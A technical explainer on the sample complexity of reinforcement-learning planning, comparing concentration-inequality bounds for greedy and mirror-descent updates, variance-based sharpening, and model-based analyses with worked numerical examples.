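Each bracket is then at most 2H in absolute value, so it lies in an interval of width 4H. With its weight, the width is 4γHα^{k−j}/M. Adding the squares over all kM terms gives

C = (16γ²H²/M) Σ_{j=1}^{k} α^{2(k−j)} ≤ 16γ²H²A_∞/M,

because α² ≤ α and the weights α^{k−j} add up to at most A_∞ = 1/(1−α). For any failure probability p, the inequality now gives a limit of

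√(½C log(1/p)) ≤ 2√2 γH √(A_∞ log(1/p)/M) ≤ 3H √(A_∞ log(1/p)/M).

This is a limit for one pair, one update and one sign of the error. The loss bound needs it for all SA pairs, all K updates and both signs, which makes 2KSA ways to fail. The probability that at least one of them happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This step, known as the union bound, needs no independence. Kozuno and colleagues set p = δ/(8KSA), so the total is at most δ/4, and they reserve the rest of δ for other events in their full proof. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ/4,

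|E_k(s,a)| < 3H √(A_∞ι/M) for every s, a and k, with ι = log(8KSA/δ).

Multiplying the bound on E_k by 1−α gives a bound of 3H√((1−α)ι/M) on the average error. The same argument for a single update gives 3H√(ι/M). Adding up the sizes of the errors would have given a bound on E_k of A_∞ times the single-update bound, instead of √A_∞ times.

The bound covers every update at once, so planning can stop early based on intermediate results without invalidating the guarantee. The union bound also adds little to ι, which grows by only 2.3 when the number of states increases tenfold.

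### Why greedy errors need a cruder bound

Greedy updates with fresh samples have errors with mean zero too. What differs is how the errors combine. For value iteration, Scherrer and Lesner write the discounted errors in the estimate behind a cycle of m policies as

Σ_{i=1}^{m−1} γ^i P_{π_k}P_{π_{k−1}}…P_{π_{k−i+1}} ε_{k−i},

where P_π is the table of state-to-state probabilities under π. The product of tables gives the probability of being in each state after i steps, and these probabilities are the weights on ε_{k−i}. As in Munos's signed bounds, the weights depend on policies that the planner chooses after the error has occurred. An error with mean zero can have a nonzero mean once we multiply it by a weight that depends on it.

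The start state of the two-loop problem shows the effect. Loops 1 and 2 have true values of 5.26 and 4.81. Suppose the planner knows the first value exactly but makes an error of +0.5 or −0.5, with equal probability, in the second. After a positive error, loop 2 looks better, so the greedy policy goes there and the error has a weight of 0.9. After a negative error, the policy goes to loop 1 and the error has a weight of zero. The weighted error therefore has a mean of ½ × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. With a constant weight, the mean would be zero. Planning in a fixed model favors overestimates in the same way.

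We could restore fixed weights by bounding the sum for every sequence of policies and taking a union bound over the sequences. However, with 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and the logarithm of the number of 100-policy sequences is 693. When ι is about 13, adding 693 makes the bound about seven times larger, which outweighs the reduction that averaging over a horizon of 10 would give.

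The simplest alternative is to bound each ε_j separately and add the bounds, which ignores any cancellation between the errors. Kozuno and colleagues also do this for a sum of the same kind in their analysis of v_k.

The mirror-descent loss bound also contains the terms (D_j − D*_j)E_{k−j}, which involve averages over states that depend on the policies. The union bound controls these terms however the planner chose its policies, because it limits E_{k−j} at every pair, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. This step still loses any cancellation between different pairs and any further cancellation between E_k and E_{k−1}.

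The martingale argument still works if a weight depends on samples drawn before the error it multiplies, provided the weight has a fixed upper limit. The weight must not depend on that error or on later ones, which is why an error-dependent penalty like that of Kitamura and colleagues can introduce a bias.

### A case with 200 million samples

Take 10 states, 2 actions, γ = α = 0.9, K = 100 updates, M = 100,000 samples per pair in each update, and δ = 0.05. The planner draws 200 million samples in total. Then H = A_∞ = 10 and

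ι = log(8 × 100 × 10 × 2/0.05) = log(320,000) = 12.7.

The limit on a single error is 3 × 10 × √(12.7/100,000) = 0.34. The limit on the accumulated error is √10 times this, or 1.07, so the limit on the average error is 0.11. Each limit fails with probability at most 0.0125.

| | Last greedy policy | Cycle of greedy policies | Mirror descent, non-stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the error | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
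| Multiplied by | 2γH² = 180 | 2γH = 18 | 2H = 20 |
| Bound on the loss | 61 | 6.1 | 2.1 |

The effect of the starting estimate is below 0.01 for mirror descent and similarly small for the others. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the first bound is useless. The other two are informative, and the mirror-descent bound is about a third of the greedy-cycle bound.

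Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same number of updates. The starting estimate's influence fades faster with greedy updates, so the greedy method could use fewer updates with more samples in each. With the same 200 million samples split across 44 greedy updates or 63 mirror-descent updates, the bounds are about 4 and 1.8 respectively, so mirror descent keeps a smaller advantage.

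Both bounds are also larger than necessary. Kozuno and colleagues allow rewards between −1 and 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value estimates lie between 0 and H, so each bracket lies in an interval of width H rather than 4H. The squared weights also add up to at most 5.3 here, not 10. With these changes and no rounding, the limits on the single and average errors fall to 0.072 and 0.016, and the bounds on the loss fall from 6.1 to 1.3 and from 2.1 to 0.33. The better constants do not change how the bounds grow with the horizon.

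The exponential form of the inequality matters more than its constants. There are 2,000 combinations of update and pair, so the bound for each may fail with probability at most 0.0125/2,000. At that probability, Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a bound of 400 standard deviations. Azuma-Hoeffding gives a bound of only 5 times the largest standard deviation possible for an interval of the given width.

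These figures compare guarantees, not actual performance. In a particular problem, a greedy planner with this much data may well lose nothing.

### The fourth power of the horizon

For any α < 1, the error part of the mirror-descent loss bound is

2H × 3H√((1−α)ι/M) = 6H²√((1−α)ι/M).

Setting this equal to a target accuracy e and solving for M gives

M = 36H⁴(1−α)ι/e².

With α = γ, the factor 1−α is 1/H, so each update needs about 36H³ι/e² samples per pair. The number of updates must be of order H, up to a logarithm, for the effect of the starting estimate to fade. The total is therefore of order

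SA × H × H³/e² = SAH⁴/e².

In the case above, reaching a bound of 1 would take about 456,000 samples per pair in each update, or 913 million in total.

A longer memory does not help. It reduces M in proportion to 1−α but raises the number of updates in proportion to 1/(1−α), so α drops out of the total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| Method | Samples per pair in one update | Updates | Total per pair |
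|---|---|---|---|
| Last greedy policy | H⁶/e² | H | H⁷/e² |
| Cycle of greedy policies | H⁴/e² | H | H⁵/e² |
| Mirror descent, α = γ | H³/e² | H | H⁴/e² |
| Mirror descent, α = 1 − 1/H² | H²/e² | H² | H⁴/e² |
| Mirror descent, α = 1 | H²/e | H²/e | H⁴/e² |

The mirror-descent rows are for the non-stationary policy. In all three, the error bound matches, up to a constant, what one would get by pooling all KM samples from a pair into a single estimate. With equal weights the match is exact, because the average error is at most 3H√(ι/(KM)), so splitting the samples over many updates does not loosen the bound. *Speedy Q-Learning* has the same H⁴ in its guarantee.

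The established minimum number of samples for this problem is lower. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives it as SAH³/e² up to logarithmic factors, with matching upper and lower bounds. With only that many samples, Kozuno and colleagues' Azuma-Hoeffding argument guarantees a loss of order e√H instead of e. They write that no other choice of settings seems to close the gap.

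For mirror descent, the extra H comes from the proof rather than the algorithm. Kozuno and colleagues replace Azuma-Hoeffding with an inequality that uses the variance, and show that the same updates need only order SAH³/e² samples when e is at most 1/√H. For ordinary Q-learning, they cite a result that H⁴ is the true rate for learning the action values, so a better proof can't remove the extra factor there.

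Liu finds a similar excess in a different problem, where the objective includes a Kullback-Leibler penalty with weight β and the planner uses a single estimated model. With N samples per pair, the squared error in an action value is of order H³/N. Assuming the worst error at every state and summing over H steps gives a loss of order H⁴/(βN). Liu instead follows the errors along the agent's path, where the Bellman equation relates them, and obtains a loss of order H³/(βN) once N is large enough. In simulations of a problem much like the two-loop one, with H between 20 and 320, the loss multiplied by βN grew as H to the power 3.02.

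In the Azuma-Hoeffding argument, one factor of H in 6H² comes from adding up errors over the horizon and the other from the largest possible range of the value estimates. Squaring both gives H⁴. But the estimates rarely vary over their full range from one step to the next. In loop 1, the next state is worth 5.26 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation of the next value is 1.6, while the allowed range is 10. An inequality that uses the variance can therefore give a tighter bound.

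## How do variance-based inequalities remove the extra factor of the horizon?

The total reward never exceeds H, so the value of the next state cannot vary over its full range at every step. Over a whole horizon, the typical one-step standard deviation is at most about √H, rather than H. An inequality that uses the variance therefore removes the extra factor of H from the guarantee for mirror descent, provided that the target accuracy e is small enough.

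### Freedman's inequality

Let X_1, …, X_n be martingale differences that never exceed b, and let R be the sum of their conditional variances:

R = E[X_1² | F_0] + … + E[X_n² | F_{n−1}].

R is itself random, since the variance of each term may depend on earlier samples. Freedman's inequality, also known as Bernstein's inequality for martingales, holds for any fixed number R_max and any p between 0 and 1. In the form that Kozuno and colleagues use, it is

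Pr( X_1 + … + X_n ≥ √(2R_max log(1/p)) + (2b/3) log(1/p) and R ≤ R_max ) ≤ p.

The proof follows the same steps as for Azuma-Hoeffding, with a different bound on each exponential factor. The function (e^x − 1 − x)/x² increases with x, so for any t > 0 and X ≤ b,

e^{tX} ≤ 1 + tX + gX², where g = (e^{tb} − 1 − tb)/b².

If X has mean zero and variance σ², then E[e^{tX}] ≤ 1 + gσ² ≤ e^{gσ²}. Multiplying the factors one at a time shows that exp(t(X_1 + … + X_n) − gR) has a mean of at most 1. Markov's inequality and a good choice of t then give the result. For small t, g is close to t²/2, so the exponent is about t²σ²/2. For a variable in an interval of width c, the exponent in Hoeffding's lemma is t²c²/8. Such a variable has a variance of at most c²/4, and the two exponents agree only when the variance equals c²/4.

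The table compares the two inequalities for an agent that averages v over 10,000 samples of the next state. The values of v lie between 0 and 10, and each limit may fail with probability 0.001.

| Value of the next state | Standard deviation | Azuma-Hoeffding limit | Freedman limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0, equally likely | 5.0 | 0.186 | 0.190 |
| Loop 1: 5.26 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 1.6 | 0.186 | 0.063 |
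| 10 with probability 0.001, otherwise 0 | 0.32 | 0.186 | 0.016 |

For the rare event in the last row, Azuma-Hoeffding would need about 1.3 million samples to give the limit that Freedman's inequality gives with 10,000. In the first row, the variance is as large as possible, and Freedman's inequality is slightly worse because of its second term. That term also dominates when there are few samples. With only 10 samples of the rare event, Azuma-Hoeffding gives a limit of 5.9 and Freedman's inequality gives 5.0, so knowing the variance hardly helps.

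### Loops that seldom end

A small variance at one step removes a factor of H only if the variance can't be large wherever errors matter most. In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) use a two-state process to show why it can't be. The two-loop problem gives the same result with less algebra.

If a loop continues with probability p, a small error in p̂ shifts the estimate of its value, V = 1/(1−γp), by about γV²(p̂−p). With N samples, p̂ has variance p(1−p)/N, so the variance of the estimated value is about

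γ²V⁴p(1−p)/N.

Since 1−p ≤ 1−γp = 1/V, this is at most V³/N, and so at most H³/N. An inequality that ignores the variance has to use the largest possible value, p(1−p) = 1/4, which gives order V⁴/N, or H⁴/N for the most valuable loops. The actual variance is much smaller for these loops because a loop is valuable only if it seldom ends, in which case nearly all its samples are the same. With γ = p = 0.99 and 10,000 samples, the standard deviation of the estimated value is about 2.5, whereas the largest possible variance would give about 12.5.

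### One-step variances add up to the variance of the return

The same trade-off between value and variance holds in every environment. Let V be the value of a fixed deterministic policy, and let G be the return, the total discounted reward that the agent actually receives. From state s, G has mean V(s) and variance Z(s). Let σ²(s) be the variance of V at the next state.

If the agent starts in s_0 and moves to s_1, and G_1 is its return from s_1 onwards, then

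G − V(s_0) = γ[V(s_1) − PV(s_0)] + γ[G_1 − V(s_1)].

The first bracket is the surprise in the next state, and the second is all the later surprises. The second has mean zero whatever s_1 is, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add:

Z(s) = γ²σ²(s) + γ²PZ(s).

Applying this equation to its own last term again and again gives

Z(s_0) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^{2(t+1)} E[σ²(s_t)].

The discounted one-step variances thus add up to the variance of the return. The return lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. The one-step standard deviation therefore cannot be of order H at each of H steps, because the variances would then add up to order H³.

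The loss bound contains a sum of standard deviations, with weights γ^t instead of γ^{2t}, so two more steps are necessary. First, rewrite the recursion as γ²σ² = Z − γ²PZ and add it up along the trajectory with weights γ^t. Most of the Z terms cancel:

Σ_{t≥0} γ^t E[γ²σ²(s_t)] = Z(s_0) + (1−γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^t E[Z(s_t)] ≤ 2Z_max,

where Z_max is the largest Z(s). Second, the weights γ^t sum to H, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

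Σ_{t≥0} γ^{t+1} E[σ(s_t)] ≤ √(2H Z_max).

Kozuno and colleagues allow rewards from −1 to 1, so Z_max ≤ H² and the bound is √(2H³). Replacing every standard deviation with H would instead give about H². At H = 10 the two bounds are 45 and 100, and at H = 100 they are about 1,400 and 10,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, the first bound falls to √(H³/2), which is 22 at H = 10. The actual sum for an agent in loop 1 is 7.5.

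Kozuno and colleagues credit this technique to Azar, Munos and Kappen and to Lattimore and Hutter. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1982 paper by Sobel for the bound on the summed variances. They used the technique to analyse an agent that gathers its own data, and obtained a dependence on H³ for environments where each action has at most two possible next states.

Mirror descent requires a version of the variance recursion for non-stationary policies. The recursion still holds if each policy has its own variance. If Z_k is the variance of the return of the policy that starts with π_k, and σ_k² is the variance at that policy's first step, then Z_k = γ²σ_k² + γ²PZ_{k−1}.

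### A coarse bound, then a sharp one

The total-variance argument applies to the true values of policies, but the variance of the accumulated error E_k depends on the planner's running estimates v_k. These estimates are not the value of any policy, so nothing yet prevents them from varying by order H at every step.

Kozuno and colleagues solve this problem by bounding the errors twice. They first use the Azuma-Hoeffding bounds on ε_k and E_k to show that the estimates are roughly right. With order H²ι/e² samples per pair in each update, v_k comes within order He of V* once the effect of the starting estimate has faded. Two functions that differ by at most x have one-step standard deviations that differ by at most x, so

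σ(v_k) ≤ σ(V*) + order He.

If e ≤ 1/√H, the extra term is at most of order √H. Over a horizon, it adds no more than the bound on σ(V*) from the total-variance argument.

Freedman's inequality then gives a sharper bound on the same accumulated errors. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

|E_k(s,a)| ≤ [ σ(V*)(s,a) + √H ] √(A_∞ι/M).

The coarse bound has H in place of the bracket. The loss is at most a discounted sum of (1−α)|E_{k−j}| over the states that the optimal policy and the learned policy visit. For the optimal policy, the discounted sums of σ(V*) and √H are both of order H^{3/2}. For the learned policy, the relevant standard deviation is that of its own value, not σ(V*). The coarse bound also limits the loss of the learned policies to order e√H, which is at most of order 1, so replacing V* by their own values adds only order H to the sum.

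The loss is then of order H^{3/2}√((1−α)ι/M) instead of H²√((1−α)ι/M). Setting it equal to e gives M of order H³(1−α)ι/e². With α = γ, each update needs on the order of H²ι/e² samples per pair, so order H updates need a total of order SAH³/e².

Because both stages use the same samples, we can't simply assume that the coarse bound holds and still treat each new error as having mean zero. The coarse bound covers all updates at once, so knowing that it holds gives information about later samples and could bias them. Freedman's inequality avoids this problem by bounding the joint probability that the sum is large and R ≤ R_max, without conditioning on anything. The coarse bound then guarantees R ≤ R_max except with a small probability. In Kozuno and colleagues' version, this argument only increases log(8KSA/δ) to log(16KSA/δ).

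In the earlier case with 200 million samples and H = 10, Azuma-Hoeffding with its best constants bounded the loss by 0.33, while the leading term of the sharper bound is about 0.16. The ratio of the sharper bound to the Azuma-Hoeffding bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√H, so at H = 100 the sharper bound would be about a seventh of the Azuma-Hoeffding bound.

### The two theorems and the lower bound

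Kozuno and colleagues prove one theorem for the non-stationary policy and one for the last policy. Both require on the order of SAH³/e² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Here c_1 to c_4 are unspecified constants, and K and M are rounded up.

| | Non-stationary policy | Last policy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory weight α | γ | 1 − (1−γ)² |
| Updates K | 3H log(c_1H/e) + 2 | 5H² log(c_3H/e) + 2 |
| Samples per pair in each update, M | c_2(H²/e²) log(16KSA/δ) | c_4(H/e²) log(16KSA/δ) |
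| Required accuracy | e ≤ 1/√H | e ≤ 1/H |
| Probability of success | at least 1 − 3δ/4 | at least 1 − δ |

The second theorem has a higher probability of failure because its proof also needs a sharp bound on each error ε_k. Without the entropy bonus (α = 1), Kozuno and colleagues state that the same rate holds for e ≤ 1/H², but they omit the proof.

Both theorems apply only when the loss e is small. At γ = 0.99, where values can reach 100, the first requires e to be at most 0.1 and the second at most 0.01. Reaching these accuracies takes on the order of H⁴ and H⁵ samples per pair, or 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ before constants and logarithms. The sharper inequality therefore helps only when high accuracy is needed. If e = 1 is enough, meeting the first theorem's limit of 1/√H still takes order H⁴ samples, as many as the Azuma-Hoeffding analysis requires for e = 1.

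Other algorithms reach the same rate over a wider range of e. Kozuno and colleagues cite a model-free method by Sidford and colleagues that covers e ≤ 1, and a model-based one by Li and colleagues that covers every e up to H. Kozuno and colleagues do not know whether their narrower range comes from their proof or from mirror descent.

The matching lower bound, which Kozuno and colleagues attribute to Azar, Munos and Kappen and to Sidford and colleagues, is of order SAH³/e². It applies both to finding accurate action values and to finding a good policy. A rough calculation with loops shows where H³ comes from. A loop with p = γ has a value of about H/2 when γ is close to 1, and raising p by x raises that value by about xH²/4. To detect a loop that is better by e, the agent must notice a difference of x = 4e/H² in the continuation probability. The standard deviation of p̂ is about 1/√(HN),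 which falls to x only when N reaches H³/(16e²). At γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the agent needs about 62,500 samples to detect a difference of 0.0004. The better loop could be behind any of the SA state-action pairs, so the agent has to sample all of them about that often.

### What the random problems show

Kozuno and colleagues compared mirror descent with Q-learning on 100 very small problems, each with 8 states, 2 actions, at most 2 possible next states for each state-action pair, and rewards drawn at random between −1 and 1. Mirror descent needed up to ten times fewer samples. The factor of ten equals the theoretical prediction, H, at γ = 0.9. But they used only this discount factor, so the experiment can't show how the advantage grows with the horizon.

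Q-learning's step size also accounted for part of the difference. In the main comparison, the step size after k updates was 1/k. With steps of 1/k^{0.7}, Q-learning matched mirror descent at low accuracy but still needed many more samples at high accuracy. Q-learning did not get within 0.001 of the optimum in 100,000 updates with either step size.

Mirror descent ran with α = 1 and one sample per pair in each update, but the theorems require α < 1 and large batches. In further tests on 1,000 problems with one sample per pair, planners with α < 1 levelled off short of the optimum because their average error does not vanish. Larger batches brought them closer to the optimum but slowed early learning. With α = 0.99, however, going from 5 to 10 samples per update slowed learning without noticeably reducing the final error.

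### Estimating only the change in value

A planner can also reach the H³ rate by changing how it samples. With a technique called variance reduction, it estimates a large quantity accurately once and then estimates only small changes to it. Jia and Lan use this technique in their stochastic value mirror descent.

Their algorithm works in epochs of about 9H updates each. At the start of an epoch, it fixes a reference value v_0 and estimates Pv_0 from a large batch of samples. For each later value v_t in the same epoch, it uses

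Pv_t = Pv_0 + P(v_t − v_0),

and estimates only the second term, from a small fresh batch. Let u be the bound on the distance from the optimal value at the start of an epoch. Without a regulariser, u starts at H and halves in every epoch. Within an epoch, v_t differs from v_0 by at most 2u, so the range of the second term shrinks as planning proceeds.

Jia and Lan can therefore use Hoeffding's inequality for the changes, even though it ignores the variance. The reference value may still be as large as H, so for Pv_0 they need Bernstein's inequality and the total-variance argument, which they extend to randomised policies and regularised costs. The large batch has order H³/min(u,1)² samples per pair, and each small batch has order H², which adds up to order H³ over an epoch. Once u is below 1, the large batches grow fourfold per epoch, so the last ones make up most of the total, which is of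 order SAH³/e² for any e up to 1.

With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, e = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and no regulariser, the theorem requires 10 epochs of 90 updates. In the last epoch u is about 0.02, so v_t − v_0 is at most 0.04, while the values can reach 10. The large batch needs about 2.3 trillion samples per pair, and the 89 small batches need about 1.6 billion in total. These numbers are so large mainly because of the constants in the proof. Without the split, every update in the epoch might need a batch as large as the first.

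The error in the large batch is the same in every update of the epoch, so averaging over those updates would not reduce it. The algorithm instead makes this error small from the start. Kozuno and colleagues' planner keeps many moderately noisy estimates whose errors cancel. It is simpler because it needs no epochs or reference values.

Jia and Lan also bound how far the final policy can be from the optimal one. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a uniform starting policy, the divergence is at most 5H log A in every state, and a similar bound holds if the simulator is slightly wrong. The final policy therefore gives every optimal action a positive probability, which could help an agent that keeps learning by acting. But if a state has a single optimal action, the guaranteed probability is only A^{−5H}. With two actions and H = 10, that is 2^{−50}, which is too small for the agent to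 rely on.

If the costs include a strongly convex regulariser, such as a penalty on low-entropy policies, Jia and Lan need only order SAH⁵/e samples. The dependence on e improves because the regularised objective is curved around its optimum. An error of size x in the action values moves the policy by order x and raises the loss by only order x², so the action values need only be accurate to about √e. Because of the higher power of H, this rate is better only when e is below about 1/H², or 0.01 at γ = 0.9. Liu's rate for a Kullback-Leibler penalty has H³ instead of H⁵. The loss e is measured in the regularised objective, so the policy may be further from optimal in the original one.

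### Weighting a regression by the variance

All these results treat every state-action pair separately, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. *Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2023) extends mirror descent to environments where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The planner samples only a small, well-chosen set of pairs and uses regression to estimate the values of the others.

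The total-variance argument does not work with ordinary least squares, because the bound on the error at any pair is √(2d) times the largest error in the sampled set. One noisy pair therefore raises the bound everywhere, even where the next state is nearly certain. Dividing each squared residual in the regression by the variance σ² at that pair makes the bound at each pair proportional to its own σ. The total-variance argument then works and gives order d²H³/e² samples for e ≤ 1/H. This matches the known lower bound up to logarithms, whereas the sample count of the earlier method that Kitamura and colleagues compare with scales as H⁴.

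The planner runs the algorithm twice because σ is unknown in advance. The first run uses ordinary regression to find values within √H/2 of optimal. The planner then draws pairs of independent next states and estimates the variance as half the average squared difference between the values of the two states in each pair. The second run uses these variance estimates as weights.

Kitamura and colleagues tested the method on 300 random problems designed to be hard. With 100,000 pairs of next states for each variance estimate, the method came closer to the optimum than ordinary regression and used far fewer samples. With only 5,000 pairs, it did worse than a planner that knew the true variances.

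## What changes when every update reuses one estimated model?

A planner that samples once and reuses the same P̂ repeats its error in every update, so the errors don't partly cancel as they do with fresh samples. The planner still converges to the policy that is optimal in the estimated model, so the errors don't build up indefinitely. Its final loss depends on N, the number of samples per state-action pair, and not on the number of updates. Order SAH³/e² samples are enough for a loss of e, as with fresh samples, but this result holds over a much wider range of e. The proofs are harder because the value estimates depend on the same samples as P̂.

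### The same error in every update

The error in each update is still ε_k = γ(P̂−P)v_{k−1}, but nothing in this formula is random once the planner has drawn its samples. Given the record so far, the expected value of ε_k is therefore ε_k itself rather than zero. The errors are not martingale differences, so the Azuma-Hoeffding argument fails.

Suppose that 100 samples from loop 1 in the two-loop problem give an estimated continuation probability of 0.93, when the true probability is 0.90. If the value starts at zero, the errors in successive updates are 0, 0.027, 0.050, 0.069 and 0.084, rising towards 0.166. They all have the same sign because p̂−p never changes. A mirror-descent planner would also end up with an average error of 0.166, whatever its memory weight.

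The errors do not have mean zero even across many datasets. If p̂ is 0.93 or 0.87 with equal probability, the third error is +0.0496 or −0.0481, so its mean is about 0.0007. The positive error is larger because a high p̂ also raises the value estimate that multiplies it. In the limit, the loop's value is too high by 0.87 in the first case and too low by 0.65 in the second.

However, reusing one model allows a more precise estimate. If the planner puts all 6,300 samples into one model, instead of spreading them over 63 updates as mirror descent would, the standard deviation of p̂ falls from 0.03 to 0.004.

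### Why extra updates do no harm

Repeated updates with one P̂ approach V̂*, the optimal value in the estimated model, and then barely change.

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang show in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* that any planning method will do. Let ε_opt be the amount by which the returned policy falls short of optimal within the estimated model. If N is at least of order H³/e², up to a logarithm, then with high probability the loss in the real environment is at most

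e + 9Hε_opt.

The first term depends on the samples and the second on computation. At γ = 0.9, reducing the second term to 0.01 takes at most 136 greedy updates and no new samples. The choice between greedy and mirror-descent updates matters a great deal with fresh samples, but with one reused model it mainly affects computing time.

### Two simpler repairs

The loss from planning combines the model's errors on two policies, the true optimal policy π* and the planned policy π̂, which depends on the samples. Standard inequalities apply to π* because it is independent of the samples. By the simulation lemma, the model's error on π̂ is a discounted sum of one-step errors γ(P̂−P)V̂*, so a proof must bound (P̂−P)V̂* even though V̂* was computed from P̂.

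One solution is to bound (P̂−P)v for every possible v at once, which amounts to bounding the error in the whole next-state distribution. Since (P̂−P)v is linear in v, it is largest when each entry of v is either 0 or H. There are 2^S such vectors, and none of them depends on the samples. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then give, with probability at least 1−δ,

|(P̂−P)v| ≤ H √( (S log 2 + log(2SA/δ)) / (2N) ) for all v between 0 and H.

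With 1,000 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, the first term in the numerator is 693 and the second is 11. A bound that holds for every v therefore requires about 62 times as many samples as a bound for a single fixed v.

Azar, Munos and Kappen's 2013 analysis bounds all policies more carefully. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it avoids the extra factor of S in the sample count only when e ≤ √(H/S). Reaching that accuracy takes order S²AH² samples, more than the number of entries in the transition table.

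A second solution is to use the fixed vector V*, the true optimal value. It depends only on the real environment, so (P̂−P)V* is an average of independent terms with mean zero. The Bellman equations give

Q̂* − Q* = γ(P̂−P)V* + γP̂(V̂*−V*).

The second term is at most γ times the largest error in Q̂*, so

largest |Q̂*−Q*| ≤ γH × largest |(P̂−P)V*|.

With Hoeffding's inequality, the right side is of order H²√(log(SA/δ)/N), so it depends on the number of states only through a logarithm. This bounds the error in the values, but the policy's loss can be larger, because a policy that is greedy for action values with errors of up to x can lose as much as 2Hx. The sharper variance-based bound needs H³/e² samples per pair to estimate the values to within e, but using it to keep the policy's loss within e this way takes on the order of H⁵/e².

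### Replacing one state

Agarwal and colleagues avoid both costs by finding a vector that is almost equal to V̂* but independent of the samples at one chosen state s. They do this separately for each state:

1. Take the estimated model and make s absorbing. Every action in s now leads back to s and earns a reward of (1−γ)u, where u is some fixed number. The value of s is then exactly u.
2. Let V̂_{s,u} be the optimal value in this altered model. The samples drawn at s play no part in it, so they are independent of it. Bernstein's inequality therefore applies to (P̂−P)V̂_{s,u} at every action in s.
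3. If u equals V̂*(s), then V̂_{s,u} equals V̂* in every state. The Bellman equations elsewhere have not changed, and s has the same value as before.
4. V̂*(s) itself depends on the samples at s, so the proof cannot simply set u to that value. It uses a grid of values for u, fixed in advance, and a union bound over the grid.
5. Changing u by x changes V̂_{s,u} by at most x in any state. The grid point nearest to V̂*(s) therefore gives a vector close to V̂*.

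In loop 1, for example, the one-step error is γ(p̂−p)u, which has mean zero for any fixed u. The error does not have mean zero when u is the loop's estimated value, because u then depends on p̂, rising from 4.61 when p̂ is 0.87 to 6.13 when p̂ is 0.93.

The construction works because the samples at s can affect the values of other states only through one number, V̂*(s), so the proof has to cover possible values of that number instead of all possible vectors. Agarwal and colleagues use a grid of H² points in a narrow range around V*(s), which they get from the cruder bound. The grid adds 2 log H to the logarithm, or 9.2 at H = 100, whereas covering every possible vector v adds 693 when there are 1,000 states.

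The total-variance argument then removes the extra factor of H, but it concerns the true value of π̂ rather than V̂*. Replacing one with the other adds a term proportional to the error that the proof is trying to bound. If x is that error and ι is a logarithmic factor, the result has the form

x ≤ (order √(H³ι/N)) + γH√(8ι/N) · x.

This gives a bound on x only if the coefficient of x on the right is below 1, so N must be at least of order H². With 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, this requires about 6,700 samples per state-action pair at γ = 0.9 and about a million at γ = 0.99. Since N is of order H³/e², the condition limits the theorem to e ≤ √H.

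### How few samples are enough

*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extends the H³ rate to every e up to H, the largest possible value. The table omits constants and logarithms, and its last two columns use γ = 0.99 and 1,000 states.

| Analysis | Samples per pair | Range of e | Largest e | Fewest samples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
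| Azar and colleagues, through accurate values | H⁵/e² | e ≤ 1 | 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| Azar and colleagues, all policies at once | H³/e² | e ≤ √(H/S) | 0.32 | 10⁷ |
| Agarwal and colleagues | H³/e² | e ≤ √H | 10 | 10⁴ |
| Li and colleagues | H³/e² | e ≤ H | 100 | 100 |
| Kozuno and colleagues, fresh samples, non-stationary policy | H³/e² | e ≤ 1/√H | 0.1 | 10⁸ |

To get this range, Li and colleagues expand the value error into a series of terms that involve the policy π̂ as well as V̂*, so they must also make the policy independent of some of the samples. This is harder because a small change in u changes the values only slightly but can switch the best action when two actions are nearly tied.

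Breaking ties at random solves this. One version adds a tiny random amount to every reward before planning, so that the best policy in the estimated model is clearly separated from the others. With 10 states, 2 actions, H = 10 and e = 1, the largest amount is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times a constant. This change also lets value iteration find the exact best policy in the altered model after on the order of H updates, up to a logarithmic factor. The other version leaves the rewards unchanged and picks the lowest-numbered action whose estimated value is within a small random margin of the best.

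Li and colleagues also show that no method can do better than a random guess with fewer than about H samples per pair. Loops with different ending probabilities suggest why, because their samples often look identical. Fifty samples have a 61% chance of containing no ending if the loop ends with probability 0.01 at each step, and a 36% chance if that probability is 0.02.

The analysis is easier when episodes have a fixed length and each step has its own transition table. The planner works backwards from the last step, so the value estimate for step h+1 uses only samples from step h+1 onwards. The estimate is therefore independent of the samples for step h, and the error at step h has mean zero given the samples for later steps. Li and colleagues need no random tie-breaking in this case. The total number of samples is of order SAH⁴/e², because there are H tables to learn.

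### When a penalty is part of the goal

In the mirror-descent updates, the Kullback-Leibler penalty is a device for solving the original problem. Liu studies problems in which the penalty belongs to the goal itself. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s_t,a_t) − β KL(π(·|s_t), π_ref(·|s_t)),

where π_ref is a fixed reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. Fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning has this form, with the pretrained model as the reference. The optimal policy is π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s,a)/β), and the plug-in estimator returns the same formula with Q̂* in place of Q*.

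Up to logarithms, Liu bounds the loss of the plug-in estimator from any starting state by a constant times

min{ √(H³/N), H³/(βN) },

once N is at least of order H. The first expression is the usual rate. The second takes over when N exceeds H³/β², which is when the error in the action values falls below β. At H = 40 and β = 1 this happens at N = 64,000. With a million samples per pair, the two expressions are 0.25 and 0.064. The total number of samples for a loss of e is of order SAH³/(e·max{e,β}) + SAH.

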